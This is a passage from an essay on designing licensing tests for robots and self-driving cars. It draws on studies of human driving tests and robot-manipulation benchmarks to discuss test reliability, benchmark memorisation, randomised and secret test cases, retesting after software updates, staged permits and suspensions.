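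A force limit also sets a standard the robot can meet when it can't avoid contact. In the illustrative warehouse suite, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s couldn't stop in time for a hand that appeared 30 cm away and approached at 1.5 m/s. With the same reaction time and brakes, the arm would still be moving at about 0.29 m/s when they met. By the formula, the force would be about 370 newtons, but the hand would hit even a stationary arm with about 310. Failing the robot for the whole 370 would be unfair, so the tester could limit only the extra 60 newtons, which is the robot's regret compared with an arm that was already still.

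For tasks such as reaching round a person's hand to pick up a cup, a conventional planner can show what is possible, as one did in the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. But that planner had information about the scene that the policies lacked, so before requiring a scenario, a tester should check that a planner limited to the robot's own sensors can also complete it.

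## Does a pass predict behaviour outside the test and after an update?

Even a fair licence test is useful only if passing it predicts how the candidate behaves afterwards. Researchers have studied this in human drivers by testing people twice and by comparing test results with later crashes.

Baughan and Sexton's *Driving Tests* describes an experiment in which 366 British learners took the practical test twice within a few days. The second examiner didn't know the first result. Only 64% of the learners got the same result both times, and 52% would have done so even if the two results had been unrelated. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

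Inconsistent marking explains little of this, because two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton think many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass. Suppose each learner makes an average of one serious fault per test, at random. The probability of making none is *e*⁻¹, or 37%, which happens to be the share who passed the first test. Two tests of the same learner would then give the same result only 53% of the time. For a learner who averages four serious faults, they would give the same result 96% of the time. A short test of a robot would likewise reliably reject a bad policy, but the result for a policy near the pass mark would be mostly luck.

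### Driving tests and later crashes

Baughan and Sexton also compared the minor faults of 29,559 drivers who had passed with the accidents they reported in their first six months. Men with more faults had no more accidents, and women with more faults had only slightly more. One reason is that people with many faults drove less, especially at night. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, the researchers found a link between faults and accidents. A robot fleet with many faults may not drive less, because its operator decides how far it drives.

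*Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers. Part 4* (Maycock and Forsyth, 1997) followed about 29,500 British test candidates. Errors of awareness and anticipation on the test, in particular, were associated with more accidents in the first three years of driving.

Other studies have looked at who fails. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) linked the test records of 136,643 young applicants in Ohio to police crash reports. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Drivers there also take a hazard perception test, which measures how quickly they respond to dangers developing on a screen. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) studied a similar test in Queensland in *Can a video-based hazard perception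 test … predict crash involvement?* *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) covers 16,914 young Ohio drivers who took a simulator test when they applied for a licence.

| Test | Drivers compared | Difference in crash risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio road test | Each extra failure before passing | 8% higher (5% to 12%) |
| New South Wales road test | Four or more failures, against a first-time pass | 79% higher (20% to 165%) |
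| New South Wales hazard test | Two or more failures, against a first-time pass | 83% higher (27% to 163%) |
| Queensland hazard test | Fail, against pass | 25% higher (6% to 48%) |
| Ohio simulator | Best group, against average | 10% lower (6% to 13%) |
| Ohio simulator | Worst group, against average | 11% higher (1% to 22%) |

The Queensland figure probably slightly overstates how well the test predicts crashes, because the researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't. The simulator result also needs independent confirmation. One of the technology's inventors, Flaura Winston, has an ownership interest in the company that uses it, according to Medical Xpress' *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing* (2023).

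These tests predict crashes, but too weakly to identify which drivers will crash. New drivers in the Ohio study had 143 crashes per 1,000 people in their first year, and an 8% increase would make that 154. Their scores on the day they passed were an even weaker predictor, as each extra penalty point was associated with less than half a per cent more crashes over the year.

Weak correlations among licensed drivers don't show that the tests are useless, since the people who would have driven worst may never have got a licence. The effect of introducing a test is more informative. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) describes a large survey of new drivers that spanned the introduction of Britain's hazard perception test. Those who had passed the new test reported 3% fewer crashes of the kind it might prevent. The reduction is small and self-reported,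 but across a country's new drivers it is worth having from a short computer test.

A regulator shouldn't choose a robot's required manoeuvres by how well they predict crashes among people. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (National Academies, 2025) tracked teenage learners in Washington State with a phone app that recorded speeding, hard braking and distraction. Learners who had trouble parking were 33% more likely to be classed as high-risk. Following other cars, overtaking, and responding to signs and signals had little predictive value and rarely produced errors, so the researchers suggest no longer scoring them, while possibly still treating failures at the basics as critical errors. Almost every teenage candidate stops at a red light, so testing for it does little to identify risky drivers, but a self-driving car may lack even that basic ability.

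### What an examiner can assume about a person

According to Koopman, a short test can work for people because the examiner can assume they have years of everyday experience. The examiner can also rely on fear of injury, which gives a confused learner a reason to slow down. A learned policy has no such fear and will slow down when confused only if its training or a separate monitor makes it do so.

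Preparing for a driving test also helps people in situations the test doesn't cover. Baughan and Sexton argue that the British test works mainly by making learners practise, since most of those who fail take more lessons and try again. Someone who practises junctions for the test also gets better at judging the speed of other cars elsewhere. A developer can get a learned policy to pass by adding training data from the test scenarios, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve in other situations.

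Even in people, the benefit of training doesn't always carry over to the road. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a US trial in which a 40-minute course improved hazard perception scores but had no overall effect on crashes in the following year. But in another trial, a six-week course reduced heavy braking and speeding in everyday driving. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that training could raise pass rates without making drivers safer.

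Robots have one advantage over human learners as test candidates, which is that every copy of a policy starts with the same software. An examiner can therefore spend weeks on a single test and apply the result to thousands of machines, while a licensing office could not spend that long on each person.

### A high score without reading the instructions

Research on robot arms provides the clearest evidence that a learned policy can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which an arm follows written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it, according to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

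To see how much skill a high score requires, Jiang and colleagues built a simple policy with 90 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It had no large-scale training on robot data and couldn't process text, so the researchers gave it a number for each task instead of the written instruction. They could do this because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list.

| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published result |
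|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four sets of tasks | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised version | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |

The best published results for the four LIBERO sets come from four different models. OpenVLA, which is about 80 times as large as the small policy, averages 76.5%.

Jiang and colleagues tuned the small policy separately for each set and reported the best of several saved versions, which somewhat inflates its score. But the policy could not have understood any instructions, so a high LIBERO score can't be evidence that a policy understands them. They compare a high score to passing a written driving test by memorising the answers. Models with high scores may still be capable, just as people who pass that way may still be good drivers.

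They also examined claims to have set a record. Most papers publish only an average, which often isn't enough to tell whether an improvement was luck. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 476 of 500 rollouts and a new one in 484 of the same 500. If the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did and in eight more rollouts, there would be only a 0.4% chance of seeing a difference that large in its favour if the two were equally good. The averages would be the same if the new policy succeeded in 20 rollouts where the old one failed and failed in 12 where the old one succeeded, but that chance would then be 11%.

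On LIBERO, only 19.8% of record claims reported an improvement large enough to be significant whatever the individual results were. The share was 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the other claims may be correct, but readers can't tell which without the individual results. A licensing authority should therefore publish or at least keep the result of every run.

### Moving the camera

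Other researchers have changed the LIBERO tasks and run the same policies again. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) creates 10,030 variants by changing seven things: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image quality and object layout. Under the official rules, as *DIVA* (2026) describes them, developers may train only on the original tasks, and each variant is run once.

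The table shows results for two recent models, ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the model presented in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| All 10,030 variants | 80.0% | 87.8% |

ABot-M0 scored 96.8% on the original tasks and did nearly as well with new backgrounds and lighting, which pure memorisation of images can't explain. But neither ABot-M0 nor ΔWAM performs well with a moved camera, and ΔWAM succeeded only 58.4% of the time when the objects were moved. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), w²VLA came fourth of 14 overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera.

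Jiang and colleagues object that these changes go beyond what the policies saw in training, so a lower score may show weak generalisation instead of memorisation. That distinction matters to someone studying why a policy fails, but much less to a factory, where a worker may knock the camera whatever the training data contained. The licence could require the factory to bolt the camera down and check its position every morning.

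Testers need a way to decide which changes to try. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, propose a classification called ★-Gen. They start with a basic task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and ask what a change affects:

- A visual change alters the first images the robot receives. An example is a different tablecloth.
- A semantic change alters the instruction. The robot might have to put "the orange object" on the plate.
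- A behavioural change means that even a perfect policy would have to move differently, for instance because the carrot is heavier.

A single change can belong to several types. Moving a carrot, for example, changes both how it looks to the robot and the movement required. Gao and colleagues divide the possible combinations into 22 narrower kinds of change. They ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering 14 of these kinds. Open-source models often performed poorly on semantic changes, despite training on internet-scale text.

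The classification would improve the dummy-hand test for a warehouse robot. A new glove is a visual change, and a hand coming from above is both visual and behavioural. Telling the robot to hurry changes the instruction, but the robot must still stop. A tester who varied only gloves and lighting would miss the hand from above and the instruction to hurry. However, ★-Gen concentrates on one change at a time, and its 22 kinds of change form 231 pairs. A robot could cope with a new glove and a hand from above separately but fail when they occur together.

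### Secret, random and fresh test cases

The LIBERO-Plus rule against training on the variants depends on developers' honesty. A company that needs a licence to sell its robot has a stronger motive to break such a rule than a researcher does. An authority therefore needs a test that still works when companies prepare for it.

The simplest protection is to keep the test cases secret so that developers can't train on them, but this may achieve little if the secret cases closely resemble the public ones. When Jiang and colleagues replaced LIBERO's fixed starting positions with new ones from the same generator, three policies' success rates changed by less than one percentage point. They did the same with the task sequences in CALVIN, a benchmark that scores how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, and scores changed by at most 0.11 tasks.

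Secret cases also become less useful with repeated use, because each candidate learns something about them, especially if it can retake the test. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* gave learners the same hazard test before and after a course, and acknowledges that some may have learned the test instead of the skill. An authority would have to keep writing new cases, and outsiders couldn't check whether those cases were fair.

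An alternative is to publish the scenarios but draw their numerical values at random on the day of the test. The CALVIN benchmark shows why this helps. In training, the blocks on its table could start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test put them in the same places every time. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the whole range, the average score of a policy called X-VLA fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and two older policies lost 0.75 and 0.50, even though all three had trained on that range.

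Random draws can also find weaknesses between the points on a fixed list. Suppose the warehouse robot fails whenever a hand enters from a narrow band of angles that makes up 5% of the permitted range. A list of 12 fixed cases may miss the band, however often the tester repeats it, but 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A developer who trains on the whole published range is no longer cheating, because a robot that stops for hands throughout that range has learned what the regulator wants.

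However, some candidates will get harder draws than others. The authority can reduce this unfairness by giving everyone the same number of cases at each risk level. For cut-ins, it could use Liu and colleagues' risk levels.

Random numbers don't help if everything else about the test stays the same. SimplerEnv copies real robot set-ups in simulation and lets developers train on any data. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate tiny policy for each task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in conditions very close to those of the official test. Together they succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts. X-VLA, a model about 40 times as large and trained on a broad range of data, succeeded in 92. To catch such narrowly trained policies, a tester would have to change things the developer didn't expect to change, such as the room or the camera.

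New scenarios based on incidents protect against a different problem, which is that the authority left something out of the test. After the freeway incidents in California, for example, it could add roadworks to every company's test. The company involved should face a variation, such as roadworks at night with different cones and a worker walking the other way, because its developers will have trained on the recording of the incident.

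Such variations are getting quicker to write. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose scenes for a simulated robot arm, then checks in a physics simulator that nothing falls over. This takes minutes, compared with about an hour to reconstruct one scene from real images. On 120 new, hand-selected tasks, the best of five policies succeeded 28% of the time. All five had trained on real robots instead of in the simulator, so the simulated images may explain some of the failures. Somebody would also have to check that each new scenario is possible, and new scenarios make this year's results harder to compare with last year's.

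An authority could combine published scenarios with randomly chosen values, a smaller secret set that changes the surroundings, and a few new scenarios each year. It should also check robots at work without warning, because a developer can clean the lenses and tighten the joints before a scheduled inspection. Similarly, the National Academies researchers suspect that learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

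### An update is a new candidate

A developer can replace a robot's policy overnight, whereas a human driver changes little in the day after passing a test. The new policy may behave differently in every situation, because a neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours. If engineers retrain a robot arm to stop more readily for hands, it may also begin stopping for flesh-coloured packaging or become worse at gripping boxes.

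Published tests of the same robot policy before and after an update are scarce, and the results are mixed. Fan and colleagues' retraining for safety slightly lowered their policy's success rate, while Majumdar and colleagues' retraining for difficult conditions also improved performance in normal ones. Both studies measured averages, so either policy could still have got worse in some scenarios. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after updates meant to prevent it, so the updates didn't fully fix the problem, but this isn't evidence that they caused new faults.

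Comparisons between models show how much performance could drop in one condition while the overall score rises. ΔWAM's overall score on LIBERO-Plus was 2.1 percentage points above its strongest competitor's, but when the camera was moved, it scored 14.9 points below the best model for that condition. A factory that switched from that model to ΔWAM would see its overall score rise and might not notice the weakness until a camera was moved.

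A regulator therefore can't assume that a new version with a better average still passes every item. But requiring a full new test for every small update would delay safety fixes. The regulator needs a rule for how much to test and how widely the new version may operate in the meantime.

### Full and partial retests

Repeating the whole test after every update is the safest option, and in simulation it may be practical. Physical tests limit how often this can be done. The illustrative warehouse suite has six items. If each took five hours, like the dummy-hand item, a developer who updates weekly would need 30 hours of track time a week.

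A tester who repeats only the item that an update was supposed to fix can miss a new fault in another item. Suppose the update fixed the response to hands but broke one of the other five items. If the tester repeats the hand item and one other at random, the chance of finding the broken item is only 20%.

It would be better to spend five of the ten hours on the full hand item and split the other five among the remaining five items, with 12 runs each. If one of those items now fails half the time, 12 runs will almost certainly reveal it. If it fails one time in ten, they have a 72% chance of revealing it. This short retest is good at finding a manoeuvre that the robot can no longer do, but it can't show that a failure is rare. The developer should also run the full suite in simulation, and the authority should require a full physical retest at fixed intervals and whenever the sensors, the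 brakes or the policy's structure change.

A company could also get a bad policy through by submitting it repeatedly. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits 14 slightly different versions has a 51% chance of getting at least one through. US states limit how often people can retake a licence test, usually with waiting periods. National Academies researchers found that Kansas makes applicants wait six months after four failures, while Louisiana lets them try up to twice a day. Waiting periods give people time to practise, but they would not improve a robot. An authority could instead require the company to explain what it changed. The authority could also draw new test cases and count every failed submission when it decides how many runs the next version must pass.

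### Staged permits and suspensions

A staged permit lets a new version run on a few machines or in easy conditions before the rest of the fleet gets it. Evidence from human drivers is encouraging but indirect. Ohio requires people under 18, but not adults, to take lessons, complete 50 hours of practice and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Walshe and colleagues found that drivers licensed at 16 had 19% fewer crashes in their first year than those licensed at 18, after adjusting for local income and education, test results and time with a permit. The study had no mileage data, and younger drivers also face restrictions such as limits on night driving, so they may have driven less.

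Sivak and Schoettle rejected graduated licences for self-driving cars because experience doesn't give a machine new abilities. Staging an update is still useful because it limits how many people a bad version can hurt while the operator collects evidence. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has 1,000 machines and sends an update to 20 of them. If these 20 work round the clock and people reach into each one twice an hour, they will encounter about 6,700 hands in a week. The light curtains should catch about 0.7 misses in that week if the cameras still miss one hand in 10,000, and about seven if the update made the cameras ten times worse. An operator who withdraws the update after four misses in a week would reject the worse version 90% of the time and a version with an unchanged miss rate only about 0.5% of the time.

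This would work much less well for a robotaxi, which rarely meets a school bus and has no equivalent of the light curtain. For rare encounters like this, the staged fleet would have to carry safety drivers or avoid the situation until the new version had passed a physical test.

Suspension is the last resort, for failures that every earlier check missed. Thirty US jurisdictions suspend people's licences after they collect enough penalty points, and Maine retests anyone who has three crashes in three years, according to the National Academies researchers. A robot fleet needs different limits. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at its current rate it would have three injury crashes in about a week, despite being much safer per mile than people. The limit for crashes should therefore be a rate. A few failures of the same kind in a required manoeuvre may justify suspension,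 because every car with that software may share the fault.

A suspension can cover just the conditions in which the failures happened, as California's freeway ban did. The operator can also return to an older version if that version didn't have the fault, which is impossible with a human driver. To get the permit back, the operator should have to pass new cases of the failed scenario and a short retest of every other item, because the repair is itself an update.
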